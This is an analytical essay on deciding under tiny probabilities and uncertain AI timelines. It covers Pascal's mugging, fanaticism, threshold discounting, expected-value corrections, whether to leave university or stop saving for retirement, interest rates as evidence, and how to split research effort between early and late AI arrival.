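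The calculation also relies on Pascal's values. He thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, he doesn't mind risk, and he cares about distant days as much as near ones. Plenty of people would reject one of these values for their own lives. Rejecting one is harder when the reward is other people's lives, since the thousandth person saved matters as much as the first. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into an exotic form of computing that has a tiny chance of letting blissful lives continue for ever. Maximising expected value favours the research even if the chance is one in 10^100.

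Fanaticism, in Wilkinson's sense, is the general claim behind such verdicts. For any modest good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain.

### Why every way out has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) proved in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting fanaticism, which is most people's first reaction, means accepting something else that looks wrong.

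In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by a tenth of a percent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below one in 10^21, and dies that night.

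The proof generalises this. It starts with any good that someone is certain to get, and it makes two assumptions. The first is that a large enough increase in the reward can always make up for a small enough cut in its probability. The second is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A series of swaps, each an improvement, can then bring the probability as close to zero as anyone likes, and the final long shot is still better than the original certainty. This is almost exactly fanaticism, though Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. Avoiding this conclusion means giving up one of the two assumptions.

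Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave aside the option of giving up the second. Giving up the first, which they call timidity, can mean rejecting what seem to be clear improvements, though it sounds like ordinary prudence. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would plainly be better if a win saved 10,000, even if 1% of wins misfired and saved only 999. It would be better again if a win saved 100,000, or 998 after a misfire. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives with a probability of 9.9% and nobody after a misfire. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, despite having approved of every change.

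On the most natural timid view, value has a ceiling, so beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. But then the value of helping someone today depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty now would have only trivial value. Wilkinson similarly objects that a donor choosing between two charities might have to study ancient Egyptian history first, even though neither charity can change it.

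### The case for accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson thinks these consequences are worse than fanaticism. He distrusts the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. He cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, even though 1% is not negligible.

He also has a more technical argument. If fanaticism is false, there is some tiny probability at which no reward, however large, beats saving, say, 1,000 lives for certain. If a large enough reward at that probability could still beat saving one life for certain, then multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 would change the ranking of the two options, and it is hard to see why scale alone should do that. If no reward at that probability could beat saving one life, and the same holds for any good, however small, then there must, bizarrely,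 be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where a trivial good at the slightly higher one is at least as good as an astronomical good at the slightly lower one.

This is a serious argument, but it relies on Wilkinson's judgement that fanaticism is less absurd than the alternative. That judgement is also an intuition about tiny probabilities, so someone who distrusts such intuitions shouldn't put much weight on it either. Accepting fanaticism also leaves Pascal with no grounds for refusing to give his wallet to the next stranger who tells him such a story.

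### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, so Pascal should not hand over his wallet. His reason is that maximising expected utility can needlessly leave someone, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". The idea of discounting such small probabilities goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

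One of Monton's reasons for ignoring tiny probabilities, which Wilkinson discusses, is that we only live once. Maximising expected value does well on average over many repetitions of a gamble, but Pascal would have to meet about 10 quadrillion muggers before he could expect one of them to pay up. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for personal choices, but replies that for moral choices the repetitions can be spread over many people, so even very long shots succeed eventually. That works for moderately long shots, but if all 8 billion people alive took a separate one-in-10-quadrillion gamble, the chance that even one of them won would still be less than one in a million. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a large assumption.

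Setting a threshold for ignoring small probabilities is difficult. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 998, there are 1,000 possible results, each with a probability of one in 1,000, and the average win is almost $500. Someone who ignored every outcome with a probability below 1% would ignore all of them and see no reason to play.

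Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how one divides the risk. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a danger with a one in 100 chance of happening this century has only about a one in 5 billion chance in any given minute. A person who considered the danger one minute at a time would never act on it.

Ignoring small chances can also make someone reverse her decisions as events unfold. Suppose she ignores chances below one in 1,000 and holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a coin lands heads and a one in 1,000 draw then succeeds. Before the toss, the overall chance is one in 2,000, which is below her threshold, so she would sell the ticket for a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to one in 1,000, and she would pay hundreds of dollars to buy the ticket back. Philosophers look for series of trades, called money pumps, that turn such reversals into a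 guaranteed loss. Petra Kosonen, who has examined many versions of the threshold rule, thinks one of these pumps is a particularly difficult challenge for it.

More careful rules avoid some of these problems. Beckstead and Thomas describe one that groups outcomes by how good they are and gives almost no weight to the best and worst ends of the range. It handles Pruss's game because most of the results lie in the middle, but it is still timid and has the drawbacks described above. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule of this sort either brings back verdicts much like the fanatic's or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

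So thresholds probably don't work as an exact theory of rational choice, but they can still be a decent rule of thumb if we apply them to policies instead of single acts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the example of seatbelts. The chance that a seatbelt matters on one drive may be about one in a million, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so it makes sense to wear one every time. A policy of paying Pascal's muggers fails this test. If Pascal met one every day for 50 years and always paid, his chance of ever being rewarded would be about two in a trillion.

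### Correcting the estimate

Another response is to question the expected value calculation itself. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticized people who multiply together several guesses, get an enormous number, and treat it as the value of a donation. He argued that a rough estimate should be combined with what one already knows about how much good such actions usually do. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics.

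Say that experience suggests a typical action is worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth 10, but so roughly that the error in the estimate also has a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, the right combination is an average in which each number gets a weight of one over its standard deviation squared. That is 1 for experience and 1/100 for the estimate:

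(1 × 0 + 0.01 × 10) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.1

The estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. If the error had been 1 instead of 10, the adjusted value would have been 5. If the error is always as large as the estimate, X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which falls as the estimate grows. An estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001.

Karnofsky's formula reduces a claim of a million to 0.000001. The usual way of being cautious, which is to assume a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and keep 0.01% of it, reduces the same claim only to 100.

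But the result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 implies that the chance of any action being worth 10 or more is below one in 10^23. Yet people have surely done things that were ten times further from the ordinary than a typical good deed, and developing the smallpox vaccine must be one of them. If very large effects are rare but not that rare, the adjustment is weaker, and a big enough promise can again justify acting on it. Karnofsky had more confidence in the intuitions behind the formula than in the formula itself. The formula shows convincingly that a shaky estimate should move people less than its size suggests, but it doesn't establish how much less.

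*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) considers errors in the probability instead. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart at all. When he guesses that he has met the more honest sort, the mugger offers a reward that seems worth 1.5 days. The true average chance is about half of 10^−16, so the offer is worth 0.75 days, which is less than the wallet, and he should plan to refuse it.

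But when he guesses that the mugger is the less honest sort, the reward has to be 10,000 times larger to seem worth 1.5 days. By the same calculation, that larger reward is really worth about 7,500 days. So Pascal should plan to turn down the muggers who look honest and pay the ones who look like liars. Allowing for mistakes changes how large a promise has to be before he should pay, but some promise is always large enough.

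Yudkowsky considered whether the tiny chances might cancel out. For every stranger who would reward Pascal for paying, there might be another who would reward him for refusing. That assumption is reasonable in the alley, where Pascal has hardly any evidence either way. But Yudkowsky pointed out that unless the chances cancel exactly, the tiny difference left over will decide whether Pascal should pay.

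### The most impressive estimate is usually too high

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to overrate it, even when each estimate is unbiased. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten charities are equally good, and an analyst's unbiased estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average, because picking the highest favours estimates with large upward errors. With 100 charities, it will be about 2.5 too high.

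Someone who compares many causes and chooses AI because its estimated importance is a thousand times greater than any other's has followed the same procedure. AI may still be the best choice, since the option with the highest estimate is often the best one. But its lead is probably smaller than it looks, especially since the error in its estimate is much larger than the error for bednets.

The standard remedy is an adjustment like Karnofsky's. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) objects that this replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve, because nobody knows what prior to use for such unusual projects. That seems right, and it makes Karnofsky's informal rules more useful than his formula. According to *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates*, he asks for more evidence when an argument would require more of him, and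 gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

### Arguments one can't refute

Scott Alexander, who later wrote up *AI 2027*, described a more drastic policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he was entirely convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rearranged ancient history around near-collisions between planets. Then he was just as convinced by a rebuttal, and by each reply through several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted him and each other. Alexander concluded that in a field he didn't know, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, so he was right to stay with the consensus even when he couldn't answer the argument.

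The arithmetic supports him. Suppose an unorthodox theory has a one in 1,000 chance of being true, and a skilled advocate would convince a lay reader 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. A reader who is convinced should raise the probability only to about one in 890.

Someone who always followed this policy would never accept a correct but unpopular argument before the experts did. Alexander thinks the policy suits most people most of the time, and he is glad that some specialists take strange arguments seriously. The policy also can't be applied where there is no consensus.

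Doubt about arguments can also work in the other direction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg developed their formula for such doubt with the Large Hadron Collider in mind. This particle accelerator near Geneva was about to start up, and some people feared that it would create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had good answers. Theory predicts that such a tiny black hole would evaporate at once, and cosmic rays have been causing collisions of at least that energy for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. Ord and colleagues concluded that the chance of a mistake in such arguments limited how safe anyone could call the collider, unless disaster would also be very unlikely if the arguments failed. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

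That condition keeps their point from becoming another mugging. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the catastrophe likely. Otherwise, since every safety argument might be flawed, one could use the possibility of error to justify taking any imaginable catastrophe seriously. If Pascal's reasons for disbelieving in magic turned out to be mistaken, it still wouldn't follow that this particular man was a magician. With the collider, the cosmic-ray argument would have remained even if the theory of evaporation had failed. Checking the arguments again was also a small burden compared with cancelling the collider or risking the planet. When someone can't refute an argument but doesn't trust it either, examining it further is often more sensible than acting on it or ignoring it.

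### Are short AI timelines a case of this?

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. By that standard, buying house insurance would count as a mugging. A scenario with a probability of 10% or more isn't a Pascal's mugging, and informed forecasters give at least that probability to transformative AI within a few years. Whether they are right is a question about evidence, which calling the argument a mugging doesn't settle. The student's choice about leaving university isn't a Pascal's mugging either, because her gain of 9 and loss of 1 are ordinary in size and a leave of absence would certainly affect her own life.

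The difficulty returns for people who want to change what happens to everyone else. Their bet depends on the chance that AI arrives soon multiplied by the chance that their own effort makes the difference, and the second chance can be minute. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that one person's effect on the odds of a vast outcome may be as small as 10^−30. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He needs no magic, because he can rely on the realistic though minuscule chance that a small everyday act will alter humanity's long-term future.

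Made-up but moderate numbers show where the trouble starts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years, and that if it does, 10,000 safety researchers can together cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. An average researcher's share is then

0.1 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10^−7

or one in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 800 lives. If the same person instead gave $20,000 a year to buy bednets for 40 years, at Wilkinson's simplified price of $2,000 per life, the donations would save 400. Research wins by a factor of two. If the 10,000 researchers manage only a tenth of a percentage point, research saves 80 and bednets win easily. Nobody knows which figure is closer.

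People who work on AI risk can fairly reply that acting on a one in 10 million chance isn't absurd. One comparison on the EA Forum is to voting, where one ballot is very unlikely to decide an election but few people call it a mugging. A voter has a small share in a result that voters together are certain to decide, while a researcher has a small share in the whole group's one in 1,000 chance of averting extinction. Similarly, a seatbelt is very unlikely to matter on any one trip, but the chance adds up over a lifetime of driving. Paying muggers has a negligible chance of paying off even if many people do it. A small individual contribution therefore isn't enough to make an argument Pascalian. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen also argues that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't remove the case for trying to influence the far future.

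The sceptic's best reply is that the one percentage point has little evidence behind it. Voters know roughly how many others will vote and which candidate their own ballot helps. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI safety research, and some of that research may do harm, for instance by helping people build powerful systems sooner. If the group has a 1% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9% chance of causing it, the net benefit falls by nine-tenths, and bednets again have the higher expected value. The researcher may also have chosen AI because it had the highest estimate on a long list, in which case the optimiser's curse applies. Karnofsky's rule that larger commitments need stronger evidence would count against giving up a career for this research.

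Neither side is right in every case, but the comparison above can help tell the cases apart. It counted only people alive today, and its result depended on how much good the research does, which people can investigate. If one also counts 10^16 people who might live in the future, a researcher with a one in 10 trillion chance of making the difference saves an expected 1,000 lives, still more than the bednets would. Hardly any evidence about the research could then change the answer, and the researcher is in Pascal's position. Anyone asked to make a large sacrifice because AI may arrive soon can redo the calculation without the future generations. If the sacrifice still looks worthwhile, the argument for it depends on ordinary evidence about AI and about what the work achieves. If it doesn't, the argument depends entirely on the size of the promised future, and it would be reasonable to decline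 even without having found the mistake.

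## Leaving university and not saving for retirement: personal bets on short timelines

A few people have already given up a degree or a retirement fund because they expect AI to transform or end the world soon.

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because, she told Forbes, she was worried she "might not be alive to graduate". Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that she has since taken a technical writing job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't intend to return to MIT. Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard graduate and one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 model, gave Forbes a different reason to leave university. If AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, he said, each year at college takes a year from a short working life. In August 2025 he thought full automation of the economy was maybe five or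 six years away. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that even human-level AI was extremely unlikely within five years.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, is the best-known person who doesn't save for retirement. In Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 2025), he said he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also doubted that he would need retirement funds, but he was thinking of full automation as well as extinction. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* retold the story but mentioned only extinction.

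Soares repeated the point in October 2026. Geo News' *Ex-Google engineer stops saving for retirement, says AI could kill everyone* (2026) quotes him saying he hasn't contributed to his retirement account for a decade, and reports that he puts the chance of extinction by 2036 above 50%. The account came with his job at Google, and IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* says he stopped paying in after he moved to full-time AI safety research. People normally stop paying into an employer's plan when they leave the job, so the move may partly explain when he stopped.

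Nobody seems to have counted the students who have left university, or the workers who have stopped saving for retirement, because of AI. The known cases are a handful of people close to AI safety whom journalists found striking. A June 2026 survey described in *Half of workers fear they will never fully retire* (2026) found that more than half of American workers fear AI will hurt their retirement, but that fear could just as easily make people save more. Only about half of Americans have a retirement account, so not having one is poor evidence of a belief about AI.

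### Five years without saving

Suppose a 25-year-old would normally save $10,000 a year, but skips five years and starts again at 30. At 5% annual growth after inflation, the missing payments would by age 65 have been worth

10,000 × (1.05^40 + 1.05^39 + 1.05^38 + 1.05^37 + 1.05^36) ≈ $320,000

In exchange he gets $50,000 to spend now, so each dollar he spends costs him $6.40 at 65, if he is alive then and needs the money.

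Let p be the probability that he never needs the money, either because he is dead or because AI has made everyone so rich that savings don't matter. Let k be how many times as much a dollar is worth to him today as at 65. Spending is better when k is greater than 6.4 × (1 − p), so the break-even value of p is 1 − k/6.4.

| Worth of a dollar today, compared with one at 65 | Break-even probability of never needing the money |
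|---|---|
| The same | 84% |
| Twice as much | 69% |
| Three times as much | 53% |
| Five times as much | 22% |

So at a probability of 50%, which is roughly where Soares starts, a 25-year-old should skip saving only if a dollar now is worth at least 3.2 dollars at 65. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20% over a few decades, and at those odds a dollar now has to be worth more than five dollars at 65. Some uses of money are worth that much. A dollar spent paying off expensive credit card debt, for example, might be worth more than 6.4 dollars at 65, but then he should pay off the debt whatever he thinks about AI.

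Someone deciding whether to save for a retirement in 2066 also needs to estimate the probability that money will be useless by then. A forecast that AI will match human researchers in 2027 doesn't provide that estimate.

The table treats the whole $50,000 alike, which is a bit unfair to people who worry about short timelines. Someone who balanced saving and spending sensibly before he heard about AI would get about equal value from his last dollar whether he saved it or spent it, so his k for that dollar is already close to 6.4. Even a 10% chance of never needing it is then a reason to save slightly less, but not to stop saving, because the more he cuts, the less he wants the things he spends the money on.

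There may also be futures in which AI transforms the economy and savings matter more than ever. In Caleb Maresca's model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the wealth people hold when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control afterwards, which gives them a reason to build up savings now. Say the 25-year-old sees a 50% chance of never needing the money, a 40% chance of a normal retirement and a 10% chance that his investments do ten times as well. On average his $50,000 becomes $448,000, more than if he had been certain of a normal retirement. (A dollar might buy less happiness in that rich world, so this overstates the case, but he can't simply count every AI future as one in which the money is wasted.)

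Saving is also easier to undo than not saving. Americans can empty a retirement account early by paying a 10% penalty plus income tax. If strong evidence of imminent catastrophe appears in 2030, the saver can still spend most of the money, whereas someone who spent it at 25 can't get back the years of growth. Saving now and watching the evidence fails only if catastrophe comes without warning, in which case the saver has lost some extra spending in his twenties.

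### A leave that may not be a leave

In the earlier example, the student gained 9 by leaving university if AI took over office work by the end of 2029. If it didn't, she lost 1 if she had taken a leave of absence and 5 if she had withdrawn permanently. The right to return is therefore worth 4 to her if she is wrong about AI. At her 23% probability, that is 0.77 × 4, or about 3.1 on average. Even at 90% it is worth 0.4, and she only has to fill in a form to keep it.

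But that assumes she would go back. She might miss the deadline, get used to a salary or fail to get readmitted. If r is the chance that she returns when the scenario proves false, the leave costs her

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 5 = 5 − 4r

If r is 50%, the cost is 3 and the break-even probability rises from 10% to 25%, just above her 23%. The leave is worth taking only if her chance of returning is at least 58%. Before applying, she should ask herself what would make her go back and by what date, because a leave that she privately regards as final has nearly the same break-even probability as withdrawing.

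### Why the motive matters

People who expect AI soon can have quite different reasons for changing their plans, and the same forecast can lead them to opposite choices.

If Blair's fear is right, saving for retirement is pointless and there is no time to use a degree. Someone who acts on that fear gains a few better years, so the gain depends on how much better those years could be. A student who hates her course might gain a lot by leaving, but one who likes it and has friends there might gain nothing, even if she is certain to die in 2030.

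Jurkovic's argument is about income and assumes that people survive. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a student with two years left could pay $20,000 a year in tuition and then earn $70,000 a year, or leave and earn $45,000 a year now. If AI ends all paid work in five years, leaving puts her about $59,000 ahead, discounting future money at 5% a year. If she has a normal 40 years of work, leaving for good costs her about $262,000. Leaving breaks even if the probability of the five-year scenario is 262/(59 + 262), or 82%, which is far higher than most forecasts would support for automation that complete and that soon.

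A student who leaves college to work before AI takes the jobs should also save the extra money she earns, because she will need something to live on afterwards. If she leaves for Jurkovic's reason but stops saving for retirement for Soares's, she is acting on two different futures. Elon Musk describes a third, in which AI could create such abundance within 10 to 20 years that he thinks nobody will need retirement savings. A person who trusted that forecast could stop saving without fearing either death or poverty.

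Blair's new job suggests that she also wanted to help prevent the harm. The job's value lies mostly in what she does for other people, so her lost earnings and her own chance of survival aren't enough to judge whether she chose well. That also depends on whether she needs the degree for the work and whether the work would still be available in two years.

### Living a normal life

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks extinction from AI is quite likely if people build very powerful systems reasonably soon. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he still advises readers to keep saving, have children if they want them, keep their jobs for now and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. His main reason is that a normal future might happen. He adds that being unready for one is stressful long before it arrives, and that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but not for years.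 People who want to help with AI risk will also be more useful if they are healthy and solvent when an opportunity comes up.

He asks what a borrower plans to do if her loan comes due in 2033 and the world is still there. If she plans to repay it, she has to start preparing now, so the loan hasn't given her much more to spend. If she doesn't, she will be in serious trouble if her predicted dates are even slightly wrong.

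Zvi says, without giving a source, that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to a nuclear exchange. But for a young employee who valued a dollar equally in youth and in retirement, not saving made sense only if the chance of never needing the money was above 84%, which means a risk of about 4.5% a year for 40 years. At 2% a year, still a high risk, the chance is 55%, so the employee should have kept saving.

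Zvi also recalls an earlier episode in which dozens of people reportedly made drastic choices based on predictions that made little physical sense, largely because those around them believed the predictions. This is relevant to anyone whose friends all work on AI safety, because ten friends who got their timeline from the same forecast are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

*You can't really bet on doom* makes the opposite complaint, that people react too little. It argues that people who want others to believe their predictions should act on them, so anyone convinced that everyone will die by 2030 shouldn't be saving for retirement or planning their children's careers. Zvi replies that this is a fair criticism of someone who is certain, but that most worried people think the world might end, and that someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% can consistently keep a retirement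 account.

He agrees that many people go further and avoid thinking about the subject at all. That protects them from wrecking their finances, but they also miss useful changes. People can adjust their plans to news about how long they will live. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in an essay on AI and interest rates, cite research on the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60. Carriers who learn of it early are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, when a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education.

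A genetic test is much better evidence than an AI forecast, so a weaker response to AI is reasonable. But anyone who puts the chance of upheaval at 10 or 20% would find it hard to defend not responding at all. Someone choosing a first career can take AI into account while giving up almost nothing, and a person buying a house anyway can prefer a long fixed-rate loan. The steps Zvi considers worth taking regardless are few and modest: staying flexible and being mentally ready to change plans.

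### Interest rates as an outside check

A person who distrusts both the forecasters and their own friends can look at the bond market, where investors with a great deal of money at stake have to take a view of the next 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be very high. Their argument uses a standard formula:

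r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate people expect, σ is how strongly they prefer consumption to stay steady from year to year, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract the few savers left, so expecting either utopia or extinction raises real interest rates. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

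At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong, in which case people could profit by betting that rates would rise. That bet would have made money, since the rate had reached 3.19% in November 2026, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen*. A rise of that size cuts the inflation-adjusted value of a bond that makes a single payment 30 years later by about 37%.

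The 31% figure applies only if everyone is sure of explosive growth. A more useful calculation starts from a probability. A bond that pays a dollar in ten years is worthless to a buyer who will be dead by then, and nearly worthless to one who will be fabulously rich. If buyers give those outcomes a combined probability q, they will pay only (1 − q) times the normal price, so the gross annual return has to be higher by a factor of

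(1/(1 − q))^(1/10)

If q is 50%, that adds about 7 percentage points to the ten-year rate. If q is 10%, it adds about 1 point to the ten-year rate and a third of a point to the 30-year rate.

The ten-year real rate in late November was 2.78%. If buyers shared Soares's 50% estimate, this rate would imply that they would otherwise accept about −4%, which is hard to believe. If they put the chance at 10%, they would otherwise accept about 1.7%, close to the actual rate at the end of 2022. On this simple model, the rate shows that investors don't think doom or utopia within ten years is nearly certain, but not whether they think the chance is 10% or zero. Basil Halperin made a related point in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thought rates in March were far from what they would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco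 believe, but that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect from them.

The ten-year rate has risen by about a percentage point in the past year, which is what a new 10% chance would add, but there are more ordinary explanations. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) attributes much of the rise to borrowing by governments and by companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes the rise to a strong economy and AI spending, and notes that two-year yields rose by more than twice as much as 30-year yields. That pattern is consistent with investors expecting the central bank to raise rates. Morningstar forecasts growth of just over 2% for 2026 and 2027.

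A bigger problem for the argument is that interest rates have fallen around AI news, the opposite of what it implies. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which a crowd forecast of when general AI would arrive moved earlier. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, measured changes in four estimates of the underlying real rate over three-day windows around AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows, although they rose by about a point over the whole period.

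Taken at face value, this would mean that each impressive new model made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of something extreme, which seems an odd reaction. Andrews and Farboodi list other possibilities. AI might enrich shareholders while the households that buy safe bonds expect to do worse, and so save more. It might also make government debt safer by improving the public finances. Maresca has built a model in which the gains from AI are unequal, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In it, growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. In his model from the year before, people compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, and rates rise.

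Chow and colleagues had already answered the point about inequality. They argued that the rich hold most of the assets, so their wish to spend early would dominate, and that 30% growth would almost certainly benefit nearly everyone. The second argument is fairly convincing at 30% growth, but less so at 11%. Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save heavily to afford them, however rich they expect to be.

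Because the direction of the effect is disputed, low interest rates are decent evidence against the most extreme forecasts and weak evidence about the rest. They count against the belief of a 25-year-old who is 84% sure he will never need his savings. They are of very little use to the student, because AI could take over most office work by the end of 2029 without causing extinction or 30% growth, and her 23% estimate is well within the range that wouldn't show up in bond prices.

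## Dividing research and money between early and late arrival of transformative AI

Someone who wants to make the arrival of AI go better needs to know how likely each scenario is and how much difference she can make in it. The value of preparing for a scenario is the product of the two, so the best scenario to work on isn't always the most likely one.

Suppose a researcher thinks transformative AI will come either early, by the end of 2030, or late, after that. She can sprint, which means dropping her long-term plans and using existing methods to work on the safety of today's AI systems. Or she can build slowly, by taking a doctorate, starting a research group and training students. These made-up numbers show how much good each plan does.

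| Plan | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 |
| Slow building | 1 | 8 |
| Half and half | 5.5 | 5 |

If p is the chance of early arrival, the sprint is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. Slow building is worth p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 7p. The two are equal when p is 40%, and above that the sprint is worth more. At 45%, the sprint is worth 5.6 and slow building 4.85, so she should sprint even though AI will probably come late.

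Splitting her time equally is worth the average of the two plans, so it can never beat the better one. Except at exactly 40%, where all three choices are equal, she does best by putting all her time into one plan, which economists call a corner solution. The split has the best worst case, since it never yields less than 5, and that would matter a lot if the 5 were her income. But if she is one of thousands of people trying to help, it is hard to see why she should give up expected good just to make sure that her own part isn't small.

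The payoffs also depend on who she is. A first-year student who can't contribute much yet might get only 3 from a sprint if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. With the same payoffs for slow building, the student's break-even probability is 78%. Two people with the same forecast can therefore be right to choose opposite plans.

### Ord's case for planning across decades

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should consider a wide range of arrival dates plausible, rather than have short or long timelines. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years, and many forecasters give very wide ranges themselves.

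As an example, Ord takes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and divides it by American presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later years 24%. Even though Kokotajlo is a leading believer in short timelines, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be ignoring 65% of his forecast. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier, so the current term would presumably get more today. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is later and wider, with a median of 2038 and about a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

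He doesn't think this uncertainty lets people plan for whichever date they like. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as normal just because the experts also think it may well not erupt. Governments also can't wait for the experts to agree, because that may not happen until AI is already changing everything.

Ord bases his practical advice on the difference between hedging and betting. A community hedges when it gives early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because the world is least prepared for it. It bets when it acts as though AI will come early. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little. He suspects that people already working on AI risk go beyond hedging and bet on early arrival, but he says he doesn't know how they divide their effort overall.

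A bet on early arrival can fail because the world of 2035 may be very different. There will have been two more presidential elections, other companies may lead, and policies such as American chip export controls may have had unwanted effects. Plans that depend on knowing today's officials or executives would then be less useful. People might also stop listening to those who spent 2026 warning of imminent upheaval, which would hurt everyone else working on the problem.

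Slow projects can have very large effects. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He used to think it was too late to write another book on AI risk. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to read it. He forecasts a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. If the book would then be worthless, its expected value is still 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

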